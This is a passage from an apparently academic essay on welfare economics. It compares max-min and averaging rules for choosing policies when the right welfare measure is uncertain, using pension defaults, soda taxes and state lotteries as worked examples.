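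The economist Amartya Sen took a middle position on comparisons between people. He allowed a range of exchange rates and kept the conclusions that hold at all of them. Suppose the pension employer weights the measures evenly and thinks a point on A is worth between 0.7 and 1.8 points on B. She can reject Q, because P beats it at any rate above 0.6 and R beats it at any rate below 2. She can't yet choose between P and R, because P is better at rates above 1 and R is better at rates below 1.

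For a designer who averages over measures, such a range of exchange rates is equivalent to a set of weights. Doubling the value of a point on A has the same effect as doubling A's weight relative to B's, so exchange rates from 0.7 to 1.8 at even weights are equivalent to weights on A from about 0.41 to 0.64 with the original scores. The range doesn't establish how levels on the two measures compare, so if the employer wants to use max-min, she still has to say at what point a worker is equally well off on both.

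## Can the weights on welfare measures be learned?

The argument from ignorance for the max-min rule assumes that the designer cannot defend any one weighting of the welfare measures. If evidence showed the pension employer that measure A deserves a weight of 0.7, she would have no reason to worry about a weight of 0.3, and she could average the measures using the weight of 0.7. Economists have looked for such evidence in the choices of well-informed people, in what people say they want, and in the policies that governments adopt.

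### What choices leave open

Workers in the United States can start drawing a partial public pension at 62, while the United Kingdom has a single state pension age and pays no reduced pension before it. An early option helps a worker whose health is failing and harms one who retires too soon out of shortsightedness, but both retire at 62. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, use pension ages as an example of a policy that must balance these two effects. They argue that data on choices seldom reveal both people's preferences and how far their decisions fall short of them.

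A result that Manski proved in 1997 shows that a planner may know how often each of two treatments would succeed and still know little about how well free choice would work. She can require everyone to have treatment A, require everyone to have treatment B, or let people choose. Each treatment either succeeds or fails for a given person. She knows that A would succeed for 60 per cent of people and B for 50 per cent, but not how far these groups overlap or how well people choose. If everyone chooses well, free choice succeeds for everyone whom at least one treatment would help, which could be the whole population. If everyone chooses as badly as possible, it succeeds only for people whom both treatments would help, who could be as few as 10 per cent. The success rate under free choice could therefore be anything from 10 to 100 per cent.

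If the two treatments' success rates add up to C, free choice succeeds at a rate between max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1). This range is narrow only if both treatments nearly always fail or both nearly always succeed. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that behavioural economists should stop claiming to know the best paternalistic policy and treat the choice of policy as planning under uncertainty. A researcher cannot learn the weights from the record of people's choices alone.

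### Informed people as the standard

Researchers can also add a comparison with people who do not make the suspected mistake. If these people otherwise resemble everyone else, their choices indicate what everyone would choose without the mistake.

Suppose a woman drinks six cans of soda a week. On measure A, her craving is a lapse of self-control, and two cans would be best for her. On measure B, it is a real preference, and six cans are best. On both measures, her welfare falls with the square of the distance from the best number. The weighted average of the two measures is highest at 2w + 6(1 − w) cans, where w is the weight on A. If similar people with good self-control drink three cans, and three is also best for her, w must be 0.75. If the researcher knows only that they drink between 2.5 and 4 cans, w is between 0.5 and 0.88.

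In 2019, Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky applied this method to taxes on sugary drinks. According to Naik and Reck, the people who served as the standard reported no problems with self-control and knew a good deal about the health risks. The method assumes that such people choose what is best for them however the choice is framed, that the researcher observes their choices accurately, and that ordinary consumers have the same underlying preferences.

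If these assumptions fail, the estimate can be too high or too low. People may know a lot about the health risks because they care unusually strongly about their health. If an ordinary consumer with their knowledge and self-control would drink four cans, the correct weight on A is 0.5, and the estimate of 0.75 treats too much of her drinking as a mistake. But informed people may also have weaker self-control than they admit, in which case even three cans are too many and 0.75 is too low.

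Naik and Reck suggest choosing the decision rule according to the kind of doubt the designer has. If her only doubt is that the estimate of what informed people drink is noisy, she can use ordinary probabilities and average, with some caution. If she suspects that the informed people are unrepresentative or still partly make the mistake, she can apply max-min to weights near the estimate. If she doubts that impulsiveness is a mistake at all, she may have to consider every weighting.

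The neighbourhood need not extend equally in both directions. A designer who worries only that the informed group care unusually strongly about their health has reason to extend it below 0.75 but not above.

No comparison group can settle whether impulsiveness is a mistake, so this doubt is much harder to deal with. People who never have cravings may drink less, but that doesn't show that satisfying a craving is worthless to people who have them.

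For the same reason, the method is little help in setting pension defaults. In a study of framing effects, Goldin and Reck used people who choose the same option in every frame as their standard. If a worker picks a contribution rate of 6 per cent whatever the default, her choice is good evidence of which rate suits people like her. But the employer learns much less from it about whether filling in the form is a real burden to the workers who keep the default.

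### How much of the demand for lotteries is a mistake?

American households spent an average of $679 on state lotteries in 2019. In a survey of leading economists, 23 per cent said these lotteries increase social welfare, 28 per cent said they do not, and 45 per cent were uncertain or had no opinion. Whether the lotteries increase welfare depends partly on the extent to which playing is a mistake.

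In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023) first measured how sales respond to prizes and prices in two large multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball. When nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw, so chance produces much of the variation in jackpots. A $1 increase in the jackpot's expected value raised sales over three times as much as a $1 cut in the ticket price. Risk-averse players who used the true odds would respond more to the price. In the model Lockwood and colleagues fitted to these results, players give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability warrants.

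To find out how much of this behaviour is a mistake, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel in April 2020 and obtained 2,879 usable responses. They measured six possible sources of error: poor self-control, financial illiteracy, mistakes in statistical reasoning, overconfidence, wrong beliefs about how much lotteries pay out, and overestimating how much happier money makes people. They also asked about attitudes to risk, whether playing seems fun, and whether people enjoy thinking about winning, and used the answers, along with demographic characteristics, to control for genuine preferences.

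Lockwood and colleagues then added a dollar to each person's monthly spending, regressed the logarithm of the sum on the errors and the controls, and used the results to predict what each person would spend without the errors. For example, if a player spends $19 a month and her errors add 0.5 to the logarithm, her predicted spending without them is 20/e^0.5 − 1, or about $11. Over the whole sample, predicted spending was 43 per cent lower than actual spending, an estimate they kept in the version published in 2025. When they used a follow-up survey to correct for measurement error, the figure rose to 47 per cent.

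Some errors reduce spending. Lotteries return about 60 per cent of their revenue in prizes, but the average respondent thought the figure was 29 per cent. According to the regression, this misunderstanding reduces spending by about 10 per cent.

The 43 per cent is a share of spending, and it still has to be converted into a weight. Lockwood and colleagues do this by finding the share χ of the overweighting that would have to be a mistake for unbiased spending to be that much lower. On average, χ is about 0.3. Leaving aside the price and the trouble of buying a ticket, its value to the player in their model is

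(1 − χ) × (value at her own weights) + χ × (value at the true odds).

This is the averaging formula, with a weight of 0.3 on the measure that counts overweighting as a mistake. It implies that even an unbiased player would give the jackpot about 155 times the weight its probability warrants.

A χ of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of the overweighting is a mistake, not that there is a 30 per cent chance that overweighting is a mistake. The difference matters a great deal to a designer who uses max-min, but not to one who averages these values without extra caution. Suppose the pension employer learns that exactly half of her worker's apparent $800 cost is real. A forced switch is then worth $100. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that all or none of the cost is real, the average is still $100, but the switch could leave the worker $300 worse off. A max-min employer who accepted every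 weighting of those two possibilities would not force the switch. A fully convincing estimate of χ would remove this uncertainty, making the choice between averaging and max-min irrelevant.

The lottery estimate isn't that convincing, as Lockwood and colleagues partly acknowledge. It relies on what they call a strong assumption, that their regression captures the causal effect of the errors on spending. The assumption fails if they left out something that affects both the errors and spending, or if their six measures don't cover every relevant error. They treat any demand that the measured errors don't explain as genuine preference, so they would mistake the effect of an unmeasured error for a taste for lotteries. Respondents also reported spending that adds up to only about $47 billion a year, when actual sales were $87 billion. This would distort the results if people who make more errors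 are also more likely to underreport, though Lockwood and colleagues found no sign of that when they compared answers a year apart.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a preference. Adding the three questions about risk and enjoyment to the regression raised the share of variation in spending it explains from 16 to 36 per cent and considerably weakened the estimated effects of the errors. But a player may enjoy thinking about winning partly because she overestimates her chance of winning. Whether to control for that enjoyment depends on whether pleasure that comes from a mistaken belief counts towards her welfare, which a larger survey would not settle. If it doesn't count, controlling for it hides part of the harm from her mistake.

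### Asking people whether they want help

A researcher could instead ask people to weigh the measures. This is a practical version of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Ideally, someone who understands framing effects but isn't currently subject to them would choose between policies that do well on different measures.

One example Naik and Reck give is Allcott and Kessler's 2019 study of home energy reports, which nudge households by comparing their energy use with other people's. Allcott and Kessler measured how much people would pay to receive the reports. To treat these amounts as measures of welfare, they had to assume that people can correctly evaluate the choices they will make with and without the reports, even if those choices are biased.

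In the pension example, a forced switch is worth 500 − 800s dollars to the worker, where s is the share of her apparent cost that is real. If she would pay up to $180 to be made to choose, s must be 0.4. But she currently behaves as if the whole cost were real, so unless the question makes her reconsider, she will offer up to $300 to be left alone. That offer implies that s is 1, even if she has misjudged the effort.

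The method therefore works only if people see their mistakes more clearly when thinking about the nudge than when making the choice. This is plausible for procrastination, because people often know they procrastinate. It is less plausible for lottery odds, since a player who overestimates her chance of winning will probably also overestimate what she would lose if somebody stopped her playing.

### Inferring weights from policies

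Economists have used tax schedules and transfer programmes to infer how much weight governments give to the welfare of different people. They look for the weights that would make the existing policy the best one. Naik and Reck propose inferring the weights on welfare measures in the same way. For example, rules that restrict early withdrawals from retirement savings might reveal how far policymakers regard a preference for spending now as a mistake.

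This approach assumes that policymakers average over welfare measures. An employer who picks Q from the three pension policies may be averaging −1/v, but she may instead be using max-min and accepting every weighting. There would then be no single weight to find.

Policymakers also have other aims. After allowing for income tax on winnings, Lockwood and colleagues put the effective tax on Mega Millions and Powerball tickets at about 70 per cent. In their model, the best rate is 58 per cent at their estimate of players' bias, and higher if the bias is larger. A simpler explanation for the higher tax is that the states want revenue, but an analyst who assumed that they were maximising welfare as the model defines it would conclude that they think players are more biased than the survey suggests.

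Even a perfect inference would reveal only the weights policymakers act on. An employer who wonders whether her predecessors gave too little weight to the burden of filling in forms can't find out by studying their decisions.

### Evidence from the brain

Researchers may be unable to tell a craving from a preference by observing choices alone. Zhu (2026) argues in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that brain measurements can help with part of this problem. Two models of decision-making may predict the same choices but different brain activity, so neural data can help a researcher decide between them. Such data may also identify the moments when a cue triggers a craving, which people remember poorly.

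Zhu describes a model in which a person acts on λ times her long-run utility plus 1 − λ times her short-run utility, and cues associated with a drug can lower λ. Although this resembles a weighted average of two welfare measures, λ is how much her long-run interests influence her choice, whereas the designer needs to know how much they ought to count. Suppose a smoker's λ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when a friend lights a cigarette. Even if two designers agree on every measurement, one may conclude that smoking with friends is a mistake and the other that a cigarette is worth more to her in company.

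Activity in the brain's reward system isn't a direct measure of welfare either. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst follows the cue instead of the reward, even though a reward such as a good meal can still be good for someone who expected it.

Zhu concludes that no measurement determines which welfare criterion to use. Researchers who draw conclusions about welfare from neural data should therefore state and defend their criterion. They should also show that the signal reliably tracks the quantity in their model, rule out or acknowledge rival models, and consider whether the proposed policy would use the data fairly. Policymakers often don't need neural data. Zhu points out that the case for the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 did not rely on any.

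### Policymakers' own attitudes to ambiguity

When the weights remain unknown, we might learn from experienced policymakers how cautious to be. Researchers can measure attitudes to ambiguity with bets on draws from urns, like Ellsberg's, and Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti have studied these attitudes in an experiment with climate negotiators. Because the experimenter controls what people know about an urn, such experiments can separate caution from ignorance, which is hard to do by observing policy.

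However, a finding that officials prefer known chances would not establish that they should. Their preference could be a mistake, just as a lottery player's overweighting of the jackpot could be. Ellsberg's respondents disagreed about whether it was a mistake even after careful thought, and more respondents would not have resolved the disagreement. Officials may also be cautious because they expect more blame for a visible failure than for a missed opportunity, which would be a poor reason to give workers a pension plan with a lower average score. If a policy for the workers' good should reflect anybody's attitude to ambiguity, the workers' attitude seems a better candidate than the official's.

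### How precise do the weights need to be?

Naik and Reck observe that every method of inferring the weights requires untestable normative judgments. A designer who is unsure which of them to accept can still use the evidence by working out the weight each judgment implies and including the whole range in her weight set. Whether that range is narrow enough to be useful depends on the decision she has to make.

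Suppose the designer must either keep the current lotteries or abolish them, and the measures disagree only about whether overweighting the jackpot is a mistake. Abolition has a surplus of zero on both measures. Lockwood and colleagues find that the total surplus from the current design, including government revenue, stays positive until the bias is 2.19 times their estimate, which means about two thirds of the overweighting is a mistake. A designer who considers all weights from 0.2 to 0.6 plausible for the measure that treats overweighting as a mistake will therefore keep the lotteries, whether she averages or uses max-min, and doesn't have to rely on the estimate of 0.3. Under max-min, she would abolish them only if she also considered weights above about two thirds plausible.

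The same range is much too wide for setting the tax on a ticket. If players make no mistake, the best effective tax in the model is slightly below zero, because poorer people spend more on lotteries and a subsidy would help them. At the estimated bias the best tax is 58 per cent, and at twice that bias it is higher. At twice the estimated bias, the total surplus from the lottery is barely positive, but the heaviest spenders are worse off than they would be without a lottery.

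Some policies also depend on more than the consumer's welfare. *Designing a just soda tax* builds on the sugary-drink study but also considers respect for persons and distributive fairness. It examines countering manipulation by soda companies as one motive for the tax. A government that knew exactly how much sugary drink was too much for each person would still have to decide how much these other considerations matter.

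The pension employer doesn't need a precise weight either. If she could establish that A's weight is between 0.55 and 0.85, she would choose P under both rules. But informed workers may never feel the burden of leaving a default, and workers who do feel it may misjudge it when asked, so she may be unable to tell whether A's weight is above or below a half.

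## Is it rational to hedge between welfare measures?

If the pension employer can't tell whether measure A deserves more or less than half the weight, her choice depends on whether it is reasonable to hedge. Policy Q protects her against using the wrong measure because it scores 5 on both A and B. But to choose Q for its guarantee, she has to give up independence, and critics say this leads to absurd behaviour once she learns something new.

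Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion in general is not rational, though they agree that many people prefer known odds in Ellsberg's experiments. Someone with this preference may refuse free information or let sunk costs affect her decisions. They also argue that the sets of probabilities in this literature aren't beliefs in the usual sense, because nobody has a useful way of updating them. They explain Ellsberg's results by suggesting that people learn to distrust bets whose odds somebody else can manipulate, then misapply the habit in experiments. If that is the whole explanation, the preference gives a designer no reason to hedge, since nobody can manipulate which welfare measure is right.

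### Learning that a measure is wrong

Suppose three measures of welfare rest on different explanations of why workers keep the default contribution rate. Under measure A they keep it by mistake, under B because opting out is a real burden, and under a new measure C because they want to follow the employer's recommendation. The employer is sure that A deserves a weight of 1/3 but has no idea how to divide the other 2/3 between B and C. She can set a default that suits most workers (policy F), or make every worker attend a meeting, hear a recommended rate and then choose (policy G).

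| Policy | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Lowest average at first | Lowest average without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |
| G | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

F averages 6.7 no matter how the weight is split between B and C. G gets 3.3 from A and nothing more if C deserves no weight, so its average could be as low as 3.3. A max-min employer therefore chooses F.

A survey now shows that the workers never took the default for a recommendation, so C is wrong. The employer updates every weighting in her set by dropping C and scaling up the other two weights until they sum to one. If B's weight was b, A's new weight is (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Since b could be anything from 0 to 2/3, A's new weight could range from 1 down to 1/3. F now does well only on B, whose new weight could be 0, so F's lowest average is 0. G's lowest average is still 3.3, so she switches to G.

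F and G have the same score on C, so it is odd that bad news about C should reverse her choice. An averaging employer would not switch, because for any single value of b, F beats G if b is above 1/3, both before and after the survey. The max-min employer switches because F was a hedge between B and C. C had whatever weight B lacked, and the survey removed half of the hedge.

If she foresees this, she may try to stop the survey. Choosing today guarantees an average of 6.7. If she waits and C turns out to be wrong, she will choose G, and if C is right, it makes no difference which policy she has. Waiting is therefore worth only G's 3.3 by today's standards. She would give up almost 3.3 points on every measure to avoid the survey, even though it is free.

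### The cost of avoiding the reversal

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this behaviour reflects a trade-off that a reasonable person could make. A theory of choice over time cannot at once allow every attitude to ambiguity, make each choice depend only on what can still happen, and have people carry out the plans they thought best at the start. Averaging has the last two features because it rules out ambiguity aversion.

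One remedy is for the employer to commit to F by signing a contract before the survey, so that she can't switch. Siniscalchi argues that she doesn't object to information itself, because someone who can commit to any plan can commit to ignoring what she learns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a max-min decision maker who fixes in advance how she will respond to each result. If she also gets the most useful information available, its value has ordinary diminishing returns.

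If the employer cannot commit to a plan, she can lose the whole benefit of a survey. Suppose we replace F with a policy that scores 10 on B and 0 on the other measures. Without the survey, her best choice is G, which guarantees 3.3. With a survey that shows whether C is right, she could plan to adopt G if it is and the new policy if it isn't, which would guarantee 6.7. But after learning that C is wrong she would prefer G, so she would adopt G in either case and her guarantee would still be 3.3. This is Siniscalchi's example with measures in place of coloured balls.

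Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away her cigarettes, because she can't reason her way out of an addiction. They argue that a person's way of handling ambiguity is different, because she made it up herself and can change it. Siniscalchi answers that if she has thought it over and still has these preferences, her critics are only expressing their own preferences. That seems fair when she is betting her own money. But Siniscalchi treats ambiguity aversion as a taste, like risk aversion, and an employer who blocks a free survey about her workers owes them a better reason than her own taste.

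Another remedy, due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, restricts which sets of weights the employer can use. If a weight for C appears anywhere in her set, and a division of the rest between A and B appears anywhere in it, the set must also include the two combined. C's weight can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and A's share of the rest anything from 1/3 to 1. F's lowest average is then 0 from the start, so she chooses G both before and after the survey. Her choices are now consistent, but she has given up the one thing she knew about the weights, which was that A's weight was 1/3. It now ranges from 1/9 to 1.

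She can also update by rules that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed, under which she drops enough weightings to keep her original plan acceptable. If she can't randomise, she only needs to drop those in which B had a weight below 1/6. F and G then both guarantee 3.3 after the survey, so she is willing to go ahead with F.

With such a rule, her choice can depend on things that can no longer happen. Suppose that after the survey she must choose between a policy that scores 10 on A alone and one that scores 10 on B alone. Before the survey, she can give up 3 points on every measure for an extra that adds 10 points if C is right. If she takes the extra and plans to adopt the policy good on B, she guarantees 3.7. If she declines it, the best she can guarantee is 3.3, with the policy good on A. So she takes the extra and, when C proves wrong, adopts the policy good on B. If the extra had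 required giving up 4 points, she would have declined it and adopted the policy good on A. This is the sensitivity to sunk costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to.

Siniscalchi is not much troubled by that example, since the cost matters only because it determines which plan was best at the start. A related case is more worrying. Suppose the employer knows that B's weight is at most 1/3, and again expects to choose between a policy that is good on A and one that is good on B. If both policies would also have scored 10 on C, they offer the same guarantee at the start. An employer who planned to adopt the policy that is good on B must then discard every weighting except equal thirds, so after the survey she is certain that A and B deserve half the weight each. If both policies would have scored 0 on C, she plans to adopt the policy that is good on A and keeps all her weightings, so after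 the survey A's weight could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Whether she ends up with exact weights or a range therefore depends on the policies' scores on C, which no longer matter. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback, because ambiguity is supposed to depend on how much information a person has.

### Hedging to avoid an arbitrary choice

The employer can avoid the reversal without any of these devices if she gives up a complete ranking. Under a rule Truman Bewley proposed, one policy is better than another only if every acceptable weighting favours it. F and G are then unranked both before and after the survey, because some weightings favour each. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast this with a rule under which one policy is at least as good as another if at least one acceptable weighting favours it. That rule compares every pair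 but isn't transitive. If the employer accepts every weighting, P counts as equally good as Q and as a policy that scores 5.1 on both measures, although that policy is plainly better than Q.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, starts from Bewley's incomplete ranking and asks how to choose between unranked options. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that nobody has shown that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to ambiguity. Nehring argues that a rational person should instead look for robustness, which means giving each reasonable view its due without arbitrarily favouring one.

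The main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods, at most one of whom exists. If a god exists, a believer gets 9 for following the right faith and −11 for following a wrong one, while a secular life gets −10. If there is no god, a believer gets −1 and a secular life gets 0. Each faith is the best choice if its god exists, but there is no reason to prefer any particular faith, so picking one is no better than drawing lots. With m faiths, drawing lots has an expected value of −11 + 20/m if a god exists. This is worse than −10 when m is above 20, so a secular life is then better whether or not there is a god.

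This argument depends on the other faiths being available. If the state bans all but one, nobody has to pick arbitrarily, and the argument no longer counts against the remaining faith. Nehring accepts that rational choices can therefore depend on which other options are available, because robustness concerns how well supported a choice is, not how good the option is. A designer who objects to this will have the same objection to minimax regret, which also depends on the available options.

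Nehring tentatively proposes a rule under which the designer measures, for each of the most extreme weightings, what fraction of the distance from the worst undominated option to the best a policy covers. She then chooses the policy whose lowest fraction is highest. With P, Q and R and every weighting allowed, she tosses a coin between P and R, which gets halfway on both measures. She excludes Q because the lottery between P and R that guarantees 6 beats it on both measures.

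Between two unranked policies, this rule always gives an even coin toss, even if one is 100 points better on A and only 1 point worse on B. Nehring answers that a designer who thinks the sizes of the gain and loss should settle the choice should narrow her set of weights. That is reasonable, but she then has to defend a limit on the weights again.

Nehring also explains max-min as the result of giving up independence to keep choices consistent across menus. A designer who does this ends up with a version of max-min whose weight set is exactly the weightings she finds reasonable. Nehring calls this a semi-rational response to ambiguity.

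### Before or after the draw

Nehring's coin toss counts as a hedge only under the ex ante method, which takes the worst case before the draw. Let p(x) be the probability that a lottery selects policy x, and let w(x; ψ) be the policy's average score under weighting ψ. The lottery's value is then

min over ψ of Σ p(x) w(x; ψ).

Under the ex post method, it is

Σ p(x) min over ψ of w(x; ψ).

Taking the worst case after the draw can never give a lottery over policies a higher value than taking it before, because each policy can then have a different worst weighting. If the employer has learned that measure C is wrong, a coin toss between F and G scores 5 on both remaining measures, so it is worth 5 before the draw. After the draw she has either F, with a floor of 0, or G, with a floor of 3.3, so the toss is worth the average of the two floors, 1.7. The toss is therefore better than choosing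 G only if she values it before the draw.

*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which a lottery seems worthless. Someone who knows neither city can bet on whether it will be at least 20°C in Athens or make the same bet on Beijing. If she tosses a coin to choose between the bets before the weather is settled, she still ends up betting on an unfamiliar city, and she has two unknown temperatures to think about instead of one. In the paper's model, a person can narrow her set of probabilities with mental effort, and this is easier when fewer unknowns matter. She therefore dislikes a draw that comes before the uncertain event, but she may value one that comes after it, because it evens out her chances across the possible outcomes.

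*Randomize at your own Risk* describes how a random draw can provide a complete hedge. A person bets on an event in one decision and against it in another, and a coin toss then determines which bet counts. If the event comes before the toss and she considers both decisions together, her chance of winning is one half whether or not the event occurs. Experimenters often pay subjects for one decision chosen at random, so subjects could in theory hedge away the ambiguity being studied. Many such experiments find ambiguity aversion anyway, which suggests that at least some people consider each decision separately.

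If there is a right welfare measure, it is already right before the coin is tossed, which favours counting the toss as a hedge. But if the coin selects F, the employer would rather toss again. This is the same reversal as in the earlier survey case, and she again needs some way to commit to the result. If she can't commit, she should value the lottery by the option she will actually keep.

### When exactly one measure is right

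Policy Q doesn't involve a coin toss, so it avoids the problem of timing. But the employer knows that Q isn't the best policy, because she should choose P if A is right and R if B is right.

That alone doesn't make Q a mistake. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can give a patient a drug that will relieve a skin complaint without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The first drug is clearly the right choice, even though the doctor knows it isn't the best of the three.

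Uncertainty about value may not work in the same way. In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules for moral uncertainty. Nissan-Rozen argues that these rules wrongly assume that value can be meaningfully compared between moral theories. Jackson's doctor can compare relief, cure and death by a single standard. But if no standard covers both A and B, Q's two scores of 5 cannot be treated as equal, and it makes no sense to call Q a safe compromise.

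This is again the sceptic's doubt about comparing scores. It applies to averaging as much as to max-min, and it is much weaker for the pension default than for Voorhoeve's artist. A critic might add that a low score on the wrong measure never harms anyone, but hedging may still be rational, just as a homeowner may have been right to insure a house that never burns down.

It is less clear that hedging helps the workers themselves. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve argue that facing unknown odds is a burden that makes a person's prospects worse. On their view, a doctor should prefer a treatment with a known 50 per cent chance of preventing blindness to one whose chances nobody knows. Even if they are right about this case, it is hard to see how a worker's pension prospects are worse because her employer can't put odds on theories of welfare.

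Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, challenges their view with the example of a treatment that requires two doses. For each dose, the doctor can use a familiar medicine or a new one. Jabarian models each dose as a draw, with replacement, from that medicine's urn of black and white balls, and the treatment works if both balls drawn have the same colour. The familiar medicine's urn is half black and half white, so using it twice works half the time. If the new medicine's urn has a share p of black balls, using it twice works with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half and is 0.68 if p is 0.8. A doctor who avoids unknown odds at each step would choose the familiar medicine twice and give her patient a lower chance of success, unless p is exactly one half.

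The example is an argument against avoiding ambiguity one step at a time, but max-min can be applied to the whole treatment instead. A doctor who does this finds that both options guarantee one half, and then chooses the new medicine by dominance. The employer should likewise apply max-min to the pension plan as a whole, because uncertainties about its parts may cancel out.

### One worker or many

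Uncertainty about the right measure may also cancel out across people. If the same measure is right for all of an employer's 1,000 workers, P gives every worker a score of 10 or every worker a score of 2. But A may be right for the workers who never got round to choosing a rate, and B for those who really dread the forms. If A is right for a share s of the workers and B for the rest, the average score under P is 10s + 2(1 − s).

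This is the averaging formula with s as the weight on A, except that s is now a fact about the workforce. An employer who knows that s is one half knows that P averages 6, even if she can't say which measure is right for any one worker. If each worker instead had an independent even chance of being either type, the average for all 1,000 would usually be within about 0.25 of 6, because high and low scores would largely offset each other. But about half the workers would still score 2, so an employer who cares most about the worst-off worker has reason to prefer Q.

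Having many workers doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. If the employer accepts every weighting for each worker, B could be right for all of them, and P's lowest possible average is still 2. She needs evidence about the share s. If she knows that s is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible averages are 5.2 for P, 5 for Q and 5.4 for R, so she chooses R even under max-min.

It also matters how the workers' cases are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) study planners who know each person's chance of a loss but not how the losses depend on each other. Suppose a planner can either fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. If she protects two, exactly one building collapses. If she treats them equally, the expected number of collapses is still one, but none or all three may collapse,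 depending on how the collapses are linked. They prove that in this model, sharing a fixed amount of protection more equally always makes the total loss more ambiguous.

They also find that, under a version of Hurwicz's rule, a planner favours equal protection only if she is drawn to ambiguity or risk. But this planner considers only the total loss. Someone who values fairness for its own sake can prefer equal protection while disliking both ambiguity and risk.

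The pension employer faces a similar conflict if one measure is right for everybody. She can put 3/7 of her workers under P and the rest under R, so that the average is 6 whichever measure is right. But the workers then fare unequally, scoring 10 under P and 3 under R if one measure is right, or 2 under P and 9 under R if the other is. If she puts everyone under P, she treats them equally, but they could all score 10 or all score 2. Q gives every worker 5 on either measure, which provides both equality and a certain total, but the average is one point lower than with the split. If she knows instead that each measure is right for half the workers, choosing Q doesn't make the total more certain, and the only reason to accept the lower average is to protect the workers for whom P or R would be bad.

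## When the worst-case rule reduces to a fixed benchmark

So far, an employer who uses max-min has had to compare every policy on every measure. Sometimes she would make the same choice by maximising one measure, or by keeping her current policy, and she could have named that measure or policy before comparing anything. Such a measure or policy is a fixed benchmark.

Unless stated otherwise, the employer here cannot randomise and allows every weighting of the measures. Naik and Reck use the term "global max-min rule" for max-min with every weighting allowed.

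### One measure that is always lowest

Suppose measure B gives every policy its lowest score. Then for every policy x,

min over θ of u(x, θ) = u(x, B),

so the policy with the highest minimum is simply the one with the highest score on B. The other measures make no difference, however plausible they are.

The worst-case rule reduces to a fixed benchmark whenever the measures disagree only about how much of some cost is real. Let v(x) be the undisputed part of a policy's value, c(x) the disputed cost, which is never negative, and s the share of the cost that is real. The policy's score is v(x) − s·c(x), which is lowest for every policy when s is 1. A global max-min employer therefore chooses as if the whole cost were real. The same rule gives no weight to a disputed pleasure. If the only question about a lottery is whether dreaming of the jackpot counts as a benefit, a global max-min designer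 treats the dream as worthless. Naik and Reck's models of pension defaults and of present bias each contain a measure that gives every policy its lowest score.

For P, Q and R, the lowest measure changes with the policy. It is B for P and A for R. The employer chooses Q, which comes second on both measures, so she would not have chosen it by maximising either one.

Finding a benchmark doesn't always require checking every policy. A measure B is a benchmark if the best policy on B, call it b, has its lowest score on B. Every policy's minimum is at most its score on B, which is at most b's score on B. Since b's score on B is also b's minimum, no policy has a higher minimum than b.

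This explains why adding 6 to every score on A moved the employer from Q to R. R is the best policy on B, and with 6 added it scores 9 on both measures. If she instead subtracted 8 from every score on A, P would score 2 on both, and she would choose P because it is the best policy on A. She would already prefer R to Q after adding more than 2, and P to Q after subtracting more than 3. So which measure becomes the benchmark, if any, depends on how she compares levels of welfare across measures.

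When one measure, B, is lowest for every policy, max-min amounts to maximising B, and some objections to it no longer apply. A lottery's score on B is the average of its policies' scores on B, so an employer who follows the rule gains nothing by randomising. Her choices also satisfy independence, so she will not commit to a plan before a coin toss and then regret it when the coin lands heads.

If she accepts only some weightings of two measures, the benchmark is a weighted average. Suppose every policy scores lower on B than on A, and she accepts weights on A from 0.3 to 0.6. Every policy then has its lowest average when A's weight is 0.3, so she makes the same choice as an employer who averages with that weight.

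With three measures, even this can fail. Suppose P, Q and R all score 0 on a third measure, and the employer accepts any weighting that gives this measure at most half the weight. All three policies score lowest on this measure, but their lowest averages are 1, 2.5 and 1.5. She chooses Q, though it is not the best policy under any weighting she accepts. If she accepted every weighting, all three policies would have a lowest average of 0, and max-min would rank them equally. Kambhampati proposes refining max-min partly because it can leave important choices open when the designer rules out very few possibilities.

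### The status quo as a benchmark

An employer might score each policy by how much it gains or loses on each measure compared with her existing policy. The existing policy then scores 0 on every measure, so its minimum is 0. A reform has a higher minimum only if it brings a gain on every measure, so under the worst-case rule she will keep her existing policy unless some reform does this.

This follows from how she set the zero of each measure. The table shows the gains on A and B when each of the three pension policies in turn is the status quo.

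| Status quo | P | Q | R | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0 | −5, 3 | −7, 7 | P |
| Q | 5, −3 | 0, 0 | −2, 4 | Q |
| R | 7, −7 | 2, −4 | 0, 0 | R |

She keeps whichever policy she started with, whereas with the original scores she would choose Q from any starting point. The choice of baseline reversed the earlier max-min decision about the forced switch in the same way. Moving the zero makes no difference to an employer who averages the scores or to one who minimises her largest regret, just as adding 6 to every score on A made no difference.

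Setting the measures equal at the status quo is right only if the worker is equally well off there on every measure. That is doubtful if the existing policy already imposes the disputed burden on her.

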